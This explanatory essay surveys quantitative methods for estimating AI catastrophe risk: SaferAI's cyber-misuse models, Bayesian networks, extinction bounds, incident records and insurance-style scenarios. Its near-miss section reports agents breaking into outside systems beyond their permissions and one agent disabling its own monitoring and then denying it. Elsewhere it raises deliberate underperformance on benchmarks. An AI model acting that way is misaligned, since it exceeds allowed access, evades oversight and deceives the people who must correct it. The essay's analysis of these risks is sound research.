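Assessors report the result as a band covering a wide range of odds, rather than as an exact figure. They use a ten-level matrix to combine this band with a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic.

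Suppose the three terms are 90%, 10% and 1%. Their product is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100, which would fall in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Nobody could defend the second decimal place, so it is more honest to report the band. But if the chance of misuse were 12% instead of 10%, the scenario would move up a band, while another scenario could triple from 0.02% to 0.06% and stay in the same band. Bands are also hard to add up. Twenty separate scenarios in this band could have a combined probability anywhere from 0.2% to 2%.

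### SaferAI's six steps

The search through features is thorough, but in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues say it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method models a few representative scenarios in detail. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit that also produced Touzet and colleagues' paper.

The modellers first choose scenarios. For cyber attacks, they classify attackers by skill, targets by sector and attacks by type, which gives 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military sites, and favour those that have been common or in which they expect AI to help most.

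In the second step they describe each scenario with four quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success and causes $5 million of damage if it succeeds. On average, four of the 200 attempts succeed, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. The 2% might be the product of the chances of success at four stages, 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, each given success at the stage before.

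Murray and colleagues do not keep dividing the stages, even though small steps are easier to estimate and show where an attack is most likely to fail. They explain that every division forces the modeller to name particular routes, and some real ones will be missing. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same step, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen.

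The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a specialist. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test had only one reviewer.

Next, the team looks for measurable signs of what an AI system can do. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the models tested.

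In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, the increase in risk from using AI. For each of several benchmark tasks, they assume it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve and estimate how likely attackers with full access to that system would be to succeed at this stage of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually.

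If AI triples the chance of success in the example from 2% to 6%, the expected damage rises from $20 million to $60 million. AI could do this by raising the chance of success at the hardest stage from 20% to 60% and leaving the other stages unchanged. Raising either of the 50% stages to 100% would only double the expected damage. If AI also attracted 25 more groups and doubled the number of attempts each makes, the expected damage would be 75 × 8 × 6% × $5 million, or $180 million, which is nine times the original figure (1.5 × 2 × 3).

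The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation of the total. For each run, the computer draws all the values from one expert's answers. It therefore avoids the random mixing of different people's answers that lowered the mean in Bates's forum survey. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the harm per success, the team fits a curve whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve and *m* is its most likely value. If the damage per success is most likely $5 million but could be anything from $2 million to $26 million, the mean is $8 million. The expected total in the example is then $32 million instead of $20 million, although the most likely damage per success has not changed.

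### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage could vary by chance from year to year. Even if everyone knew that each of the 200 attempts had a 2% chance of success, about 2% of years would have no successes and about 5% would have eight or more.

This matters far more for rare disasters because, as Kaplan and Garrick objected, an average does not distinguish frequent small losses from a rare enormous one. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately, because their method probably underestimates total harm when a few such outcomes account for most of it.

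The models also leave out unforeseen routes to harm. Bayesian models often include a "leak", a small probability that the event happens in a way nobody has modelled, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios nobody has thought of. SaferAI sets the leak to zero for simplicity. In the example, a 1% leak would raise the chance of success from 2% to almost 3% and the damage to about $30 million.

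Another simplification is to ignore the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. More people will presumably try a crime that has become easier. Suppose it is equally likely that 30 groups each succeed 1% of the time or that 70 groups each succeed 3% of the time. The averages are still 50 groups and 2%, but the expected damage is $24 million, not $20 million.

### What the cyber study found

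Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They expressed all harm in dollars and compared the risk without AI to the risk with AI at two levels of capability. The first was the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and 12.5% of those on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task on both.

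AI at the 2025 level raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud by amateurs. The estimates for the imagined AI were significantly higher still. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

The team also compared how much each of the four quantities contributed to the change, using the logarithms of their increases because the quantities multiply. In the $180 million example, the logarithms of 1.5, 2 and 3 make up about 18%, 32% and 50% of the total, so the higher chance of success accounts for half of the uplift. No single quantity dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

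In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation, given in the output of the AI models that supplied the uplift estimates, was that current tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that these models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. For example, the baseline damage per successful attack might be most likely $5 million, with a long upper tail and a mean of $8 million, as above. If an AI model raises the most likely value to $6 million but gives a range of only $4 million to $8 million, the mean falls to $6 million. The reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders attackers.

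The largest increase, for invoice fraud, is also uncertain. This fraud depends heavily on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests directly, so the estimators had to infer a system's skill at persuasion from its skill at technical tasks.

Two assumptions probably raise the estimates. In the models, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, with no safeguards, and defenders add no new defences. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is reasonable for the short term but weaker over several years. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks. Even the comparisons need care where they depend on the shape of the range given by an AI estimator.

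The nine totals estimate average yearly losses from particular kinds of crime, sabotage and espionage, not mass harm. Luca Righetti's work on biological risk, which Murray and colleagues cite, comes closer to estimating mass harm. He asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI gave a further 10% of science students a dangerous laboratory skill. The answer depends on the same kind of chain, but far fewer past cases support the baseline.

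### AI models in place of scarce experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for the cyber study, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, and then repeat the estimates after the discussion. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. They prompted the model to play five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

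In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if an AI estimator's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human figures, its total will be an eighth as large. In the full model, the human experts in some cases estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the AI estimators did.

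Neither group is clearly right. The AI estimators sometimes assigned a lower risk to a more capable system, even though they had been told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. But one human expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. SaferAI's earlier tests were more favourable to the AI estimators. Their estimates reflected which tasks were harder, and moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences. They also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but those two groups disagreed with each other.

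*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises a deeper worry about circularity, since the AI models making the estimates are the same kind of system whose risks they are judging. If a model underestimates what AI can do for an attacker, it will do so in every scenario. Asking it to play five different people won't correct this, and its answers will vary less than those of five real people, as they did in SaferAI's study. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and adjust its answers.

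The workshop behind that paper brought together 22 experts, some of whom had doubts about AI estimators but saw few alternatives. Human experts who understand both AI and a field such as biology are even rarer than those who understand AI and computer security. Superforecasters could replace some of these experts, but nobody has shown that they can judge these technical steps. For now, the most defensible use of AI estimators is to produce initial estimates that human experts can use to decide where their limited time would make the most difference.

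### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a rival way to determine when AI has pushed a whole category of risk past a threshold. Companies' own thresholds often use words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which anyone can interpret to suit themselves. The paper proposes replacing these words with a probability calculated from a Bayesian network.

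Such a network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables that point to it. A very small network might have two causes, whether attackers have a capable AI system (a 40% chance) and whether defences are good (a 50% chance), and one result:

| Attackers have capable AI | Defences are good | Chance that losses pass the threshold |
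|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 5% |

If the two causes are independent, the chance of passing the threshold is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.205

or about 21%. If investigators learn that attackers do have capable AI, it rises to 40%. The network also works backward. If losses have passed the threshold, the chance that attackers have capable AI is 0.16/0.205, or 78%. A policymaker can test measures in the same way. Good defences everywhere would lower the risk from 21% to 11%, and keeping capable AI away from all attackers would lower it to 7.5%.

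The tables can combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 20% weighted as ten observations counts as two successes in ten attempts. If investigators then record four successes in 40 real attempts, the new estimate is (2 + 4)/(10 + 40), or 12%.

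The team chose phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money, to illustrate the approach. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same share as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The experiment is good evidence of AI's abilities, at least under the conditions tested, but the rise in attacks is weak evidence of AI's effects because much besides AI changed in those five years. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

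They argue that an analyst can build a network without data on past catastrophes by specifying the conditions that would lead to one. But the analyst must still supply the probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them, one for each combination of causes, and for unprecedented events nearly all would be guesses.

### How the two proposals compare

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, compares the two approaches. Its authors include leading contributors to both, as well as Wisakanto, so the comparison is not independent.

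| | SaferAI's scenarios | The Berkeley network |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much damage does one kind of attack do, and how much does AI add? | Has AI pushed a category of risk past a threshold? |
| Result | Expected dollars a year | Probability of passing the threshold |
| Defences | Mostly fixed | Separate variables that can change |
| Progress so far | Nine models with numbers | A general plan, illustrated with phishing |
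| Main weakness | Covers only the chosen scenarios | Needs many probabilities for which there is little data |

The approaches differ more in purpose than in mathematics. SaferAI also combines its estimates with Bayesian networks, but keeps them deliberately simple, with each stage of an attack depending only on the previous stage and the AI's benchmark score. These networks can be used to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not to answer other questions, such as how likely one stage is to succeed given success at a distant stage.

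The experts at the workshop leaned towards using several models instead of one. A model used to rank defences only has to put them in the right order. If two models' estimates of yearly damage differ tenfold but both rank defence A above B and B above C, a government can still decide which to fund first. The matching rankings are weaker evidence, however, if both models depend on the same benchmarks or the same few experts.

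Setting a threshold is harder because it requires a cautious upper estimate of the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that estimates from a limited set of scenarios are lower bounds, since the missing scenarios could only add to the total. This assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios are accurate. SaferAI's estimates could be too high because its models omit safeguards and new defences, so its totals are not strict lower bounds.

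A single error could also affect every scenario. If developers don't try hard enough to bring out a system's full abilities in testing, or if the system deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every risk estimate that depends on them. Murray and colleagues expect that a model that included this possibility would be more sensitive to it than to anything else.

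### Catastrophe without a single event

SaferAI's method requires someone or something that acts, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Murray and colleagues believe it would also work for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, all of which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists as systemic risks. The third step would need to change for loss of control, which has no baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also excludes worker displacement from its scope.

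These exclusions matter because some of the most serious proposed routes to catastrophe involve no attack or accident. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with one that builds up gradually. Manipulation, economic disruption, insecurity and loss of trust might each be survivable, but together they could weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have withstood. Power centralisation and competitive dynamics, which ranked high in the Delphi study, cannot be modelled as a number of attempts with a chance of success for each.

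An event-based model could miss much of the risk from gradual damage. Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance of collapse in the first year. If that chance stays the same, the total over 20 years is about 2%. If gradual damage instead makes collapse 20% more likely each year than the year before, the chance in the twentieth year is 3.2%, and the 20-year total is about 17%. An analyst who measured the first year's risk perfectly but assumed it would stay constant would underestimate the total by a factor of almost nine.

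Some existing techniques can represent part of this process. Engineers have used Bayesian networks to study how a small failure in a chemical plant spreads to neighbouring units. But ordinary Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, and gradual decline involves many of them. For example, loss of trust weakens institutions, and weak institutions do less to prevent the abuses that destroy trust. A modeller can avoid loops by making a separate copy of each variable for every year, but ten variables over 20 years then become 200, each with its own probability table. Agent-based models, which simulate many people or organisations reacting to one another, handle loops more naturally.

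Touzet and colleagues describe another option, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system even when no part has broken. In their example, an automatic filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions, and the human review meant to stop it comes too late. The technique could reveal how oversight might erode across a whole society, but it only lists unsafe situations and doesn't give a probability.

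None of these methods yet gives a usable estimate of the risk of gradual catastrophe. The mathematics exists, but nobody has measured how quickly AI weakens institutions or how weak they can become before they fail. For now, the available numbers come from surveys, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about large democracies becoming authoritarian. Such forecasts include gradual change but, unlike a causal model, don't show at what points anyone could stop it.

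## Past disasters, incident records and insurance-style loss models

Insurers and geologists often estimate future risk by counting past floods or earthquakes, without using a causal model. An analyst who wants to do the same for AI first has to decide which past events to count. Several records are relevant to parts of the question, although some people think that no past case is comparable to an AI catastrophe.

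### What human survival rules out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has identified. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

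P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so that rate is unlikely but possible. A longer record gives a tighter bound. The last row of the table applies the same formula to an imaginary technology that has existed for ten years.

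| Record without extinction | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of such a record | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 10 years (a new technology) | 1 in 5 | 3 in 4 |

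Other records are consistent with the natural bounds. Estimates from mammal fossils run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the past 541 million years contain 18 mass extinctions, or one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest bound, but few can have threatened the whole human species. People in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past 2 million years.

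The bound applies only to dangers that have not grown since prehistoric times. Humanity's survival so far therefore doesn't show that AI is unlikely to destroy it, because AI belongs in the last row of the table, not the first. Even the bound in the last row is too optimistic, because the formula assumes a constant risk and AI systems change every year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, as they assume for illustration, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. The result depends on that assumption.

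### Learning from one's own survival

Nobody can discover that their own species died out in the past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record therefore makes catastrophes that destroy their observers look rarer than they are. In their main example, each period brings a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among the histories in which people are still alive, the chance that any one period contained an eruption is

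(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors would typically find one eruption for every 11 periods, although the true chance is one in two, or 5.5 times higher.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion, because it leaves out how unlikely survival would be if eruptions were so common. Suppose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the true chance per period is 1/2 or 1/11. Given that they survived, their record is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

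Arguments for the anthropic shadow often rely on an analogy with a fishing net that has six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many are in the pond. Thomas replies that the size of the holes is normally unrelated to the fish in the pond, whereas the existence of people after many periods is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have found a dead planet, so finding a living one clearly counts as evidence. He argues that a human with the same information should draw the same conclusion. He admits that his analysis depends on the disputed question of how people should assign probabilities when they don't know who or where they are.

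In practice the dispute changes the numbers very little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct their bounds for the time a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, where this ability appears at random at a constant rate, the correction never changes a bound by more than a factor of two. The bounds fail only if the ability takes almost exactly as long as humans have existed to develop, with practically no chance of appearing earlier, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks they had nothing to correct. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) devised a method for cosmic disasters that avoids the supposed bias. It implies that such disasters strike a given place less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that the simple method would have given 4.5 billion years.

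People have made the same argument about nuclear weapons. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* criticises the claim that surviving the Cold War is not evidence of anything because nobody would be here to discuss it if we hadn't survived. (SSA is the self-sampling assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence.) Even if survival does count as evidence, it does little to distinguish small risks from very small ones. Forty-five years without a nuclear war favour a yearly risk of 1% over one of 10% by 73 to 1, but favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.5 to 1. The record of advanced AI is far shorter.

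### From small attacks to large ones

When a disaster has never happened, analysts sometimes extrapolate from smaller ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. By their count, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next largest. They asked whether the smaller attacks gave any reason to expect one of that size.

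About 8% of the attacks killed at least ten people. Above that level, the numbers fit a power law, a curve on which the frequency of attacks falls by the same factor each time the death toll is multiplied by ten. The share of attacks with at least *x* deaths is

P(at least x deaths) = 0.083 × (x / 10)^−(α − 1)

where α, the exponent, is about 2.4. An attack with at least 100 deaths is therefore about 25 times rarer than one with at least ten (10^1.4 ≈ 25), and one with at least 1,000 deaths is 25 times rarer again.

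Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. They fitted a curve to each sample, calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed, and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves that fall faster than a power law at very high death tolls.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | Forecast for 2012–2021, at 2,000 attacks a year |
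|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 46% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 19% |

The historical figure rises to 35% when the starting point of the power law is chosen more flexibly, so the attack was not a freak event. The data cannot show which curve is right, but for an attack of this size the choice of curve changes the estimate by a factor of three at most.

titotal extended the power law to the death of everyone on Earth. For 8 billion deaths, the formula gives a chance of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per attack. At 2,000 attacks a year there would be 100,000 attacks in 50 years, so the chance of extinction is

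100,000 × 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

or about 3 in a billion. titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously, and the exponent alone is reason enough. Only a handful of attacks come anywhere near 1,000 deaths. Between 1,000 and 8 billion the curve has to run on with hardly any data, and over that distance a change of 0.2 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of

(8,000,000,000 / 1,000)^0.2 ≈ 24

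An error of 0.2 in the exponent is quite possible. In about 15% of Clauset and Woodard's random samples, the best fit began at four or five deaths instead of nine or ten, and the exponent in those samples averaged 2.21.

The choice of comparison cases matters even more. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, make up 12% of the data and have an exponent of 1.93. If they remain 12% of all attacks, their curve gives a chance of extinction of about 5 in a million over 50 years, more than a thousand times the figure for all attacks. Both figures cannot be right, because the total includes international attacks, yet the two curves are reasonably consistent for the attacks that have happened.

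According to titotal, a different kind of curve, with a very slight downward bend, could make the result at least 1,000 times lower. The forecasts also assume that conditions stay the same, but they changed even within the data. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on the study, Clauset and Woodard argue that the regular pattern of attack sizes may allow accurate estimates of large events from much smaller ones. That is reasonable for an attack a few times larger than any in the data. But extinction would kill about 3 million times as many people as the attack on New York, and its cause would probably be a different kind of event from a truck bomb.

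AI has caused far too few deaths to establish a trend that could be extrapolated, as titotal points out. Any trend would describe present systems, while most of the concern is about future ones.

### What AI incident records count

Several organisations keep records of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news reports and merges those about the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

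The monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,700 in early December, a gain of around 25 a day. Each entry adds one to the total, regardless of severity. An AI-assisted massacre would count the same as the entry on a South Korean pupil who used a hidden camera and AI to cheat in school exams, or the one on a warning by China's minister of state security that AI threatens national security.

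Changes in the count are hard to interpret because it is a product of several things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × chance that the press reports it × chance that the database includes it

If AI use doubles and journalists become 50% more likely to report a given harm, the number of reported incidents triples even if AI is no more dangerous per use. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Time that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous.

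Reporting also distorts the mix of incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage relative to others, some lose it and some fluctuate. Deepfakes, for example, can seem to decline because editors have tired of the subject. The security company RockCyber cites an analysis that attributed a 2022 dip in the AI Incident Database to limited collection, and adds that harms reported in languages other than English are underrepresented. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database also keeps revising its figures for past years.

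The records are still good evidence that a type of harm exists and can help an analyst choose which scenarios to model. They cannot supply the base rate that an insurer would want, because nobody knows how often AI is used or how many harms go unreported. The AI Incident Database's founder believes that progress now depends on bringing companies' lawyers and engineers together. Another remedy is a formal reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that researchers broadly support one, but that their proposals have different and sometimes conflicting aims.

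### What near misses can tell

AI companies have begun to publish some incidents themselves. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

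Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. According to its own report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

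None of these incidents came close to killing a million people. An analyst can treat them as near misses and write

disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

The disclosures give some idea of how often such cases occur, but hardly any of how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. If each of the 23 cases had the same chance *q* of becoming one, the chance that none would is (1 − q)²³, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 12%. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore rules out only very high values of *q*. It fits a *q* of one in 1,000 and a *q* of one in a million almost equally well, yet if 23 such cases happen every year, the first implies a 2.3% yearly risk of catastrophe and the second 0.002%.

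This calculation assumes that the 23 cases are independent and that all of them are steps towards the same disaster. Anthropic's four cases were all caused by the same faulty test setup, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would. An agent that breaks into a website while pursuing its task may have little in common with one that tries to escape human control. A closer precursor might be the case that ABC News described in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), in which an agent weakened the company's monitoring of it and then falsely denied doing so. If only that case counts, there has been one near miss, and its harmless outcome is weak evidence against any value of *q* below 95%.

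The number of disclosures does not measure safety. OpenAI disclosed 19 cases and Anthropic four, but the difference may reflect different rules about what to publish. Better monitoring will also uncover more incidents even if models' behaviour improves. A fall in the number could mean that models have become safer or that incidents have become harder to detect.

Near misses are most useful for the early steps of a causal model. A few years ago, analysts had to guess whether AI systems would act against real computers without permission, and whether companies would notice in time. The incidents show that some systems do act this way, and they show how particular safeguards failed. They don't reduce the uncertainty about the last steps, from a breach to mass harm.

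### Dark speculation

An analyst who relies on such records may assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. To counter it, the paper proposes that one group of people write detailed stories of disasters that have not happened, and that another group estimate the probability and cost of each.

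The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States. Under a federal programme, the government sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack and asks them to estimate their losses. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium. The government specifies the amounts of explosive and caesium, the wind direction and the contaminated area. The insurers' estimates cover damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

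For AI, the procedure would run in repeated rounds:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a story about a catastrophe, with actors, actions and a sequence of events.
2. A community of underwriters, people experienced in pricing insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
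4. The agency combines all the estimates into a single figure for the known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures, and starts again with a new story.

In the researchers' example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people travel in the contaminated cars. A useful story should include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In this one, the authorities could monitor AI systems for requests like the terrorist's and respond by checking laboratories.

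The mathematics comes from insurance. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from each, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, regardless of when the last one happened, and the average loss is ξ. The expected loss per year is then λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each story moves an event from the last group into the second. An invented example shows the effect:

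| Source of loss | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Scenario A | 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Scenario B | 1 in 100 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Scenario C | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $500 million |

The total is $900 million a year, but an analyst who looks only at the record sees $100 million of it. If she thinks of a share π of the imagined risk without a formal procedure, her error is (π − 1) × λξ, summed over the scenarios. With π at one quarter, she misses $600 million a year. She also underestimates how much losses vary. Scenario C costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, but the standard deviation of its annual losses is about $16 billion, more than 30 times their average.

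Carpenter and colleagues conclude that speculation improves on the historical record. But they measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimate, and assume that the underwriters' mistakes about losses cancel out on average. If scenario C will really happen once in 10,000 years, the true total is $450 million. The underwriters' figure is then $450 million too high, a larger error than that of the record alone, which is $350 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues do consider overanxious estimates, and they keep writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically. This should help if the underwriters have some basis for their scepticism.

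The terrorism programme supports only half of the proposal, because it mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers know which buildings they cover in Atlanta, but nobody has comparable knowledge about how often terrorists will use AI to make nerve agents. Specifying a precise place and time makes the loss easier to calculate, but it worsens this problem by reducing the probability of that exact event to almost nothing. The underwriters therefore have to decide how wide a class of similar events the scenario represents, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail is enough.

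The paper acknowledges other limits. Real catastrophes may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new way to attack, and one may set off another. Writers may keep returning to dramatic or familiar dangers. Malicious people could learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI system might choose a course of action nobody had written about, so some stories may have to remain secret. The method also excludes slow, continuous harm by design, so it does not help with gradual catastrophe. The paper does not test the procedure with real estimates, and it argues that trying the procedure is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

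The method works least well for extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of everyone would cost $80 quadrillion. A single extinction scenario with a one-in-a-million chance per year would then add $80 billion to the expected loss, nearly 90 times the total in the table. If the underwriters put the chance at one in 100 million instead, the scenario would add $800 million, and no insurer has claims data that could show which probability is more accurate.

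## Assessments by governments, international panels and AI companies

Governments assess AI risk to plan for dangers that insurers cannot price, and AI companies assess it to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Both publish their assessments, but few give a probability of catastrophe. Most describe the evidence in words, assign the risk to a broad category, or name AI abilities that call for extra safeguards.

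### The International AI Safety Report

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked scientists for a shared account of the evidence on AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full version of that account and covers research published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report examines "emerging risks" from the most capable systems: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

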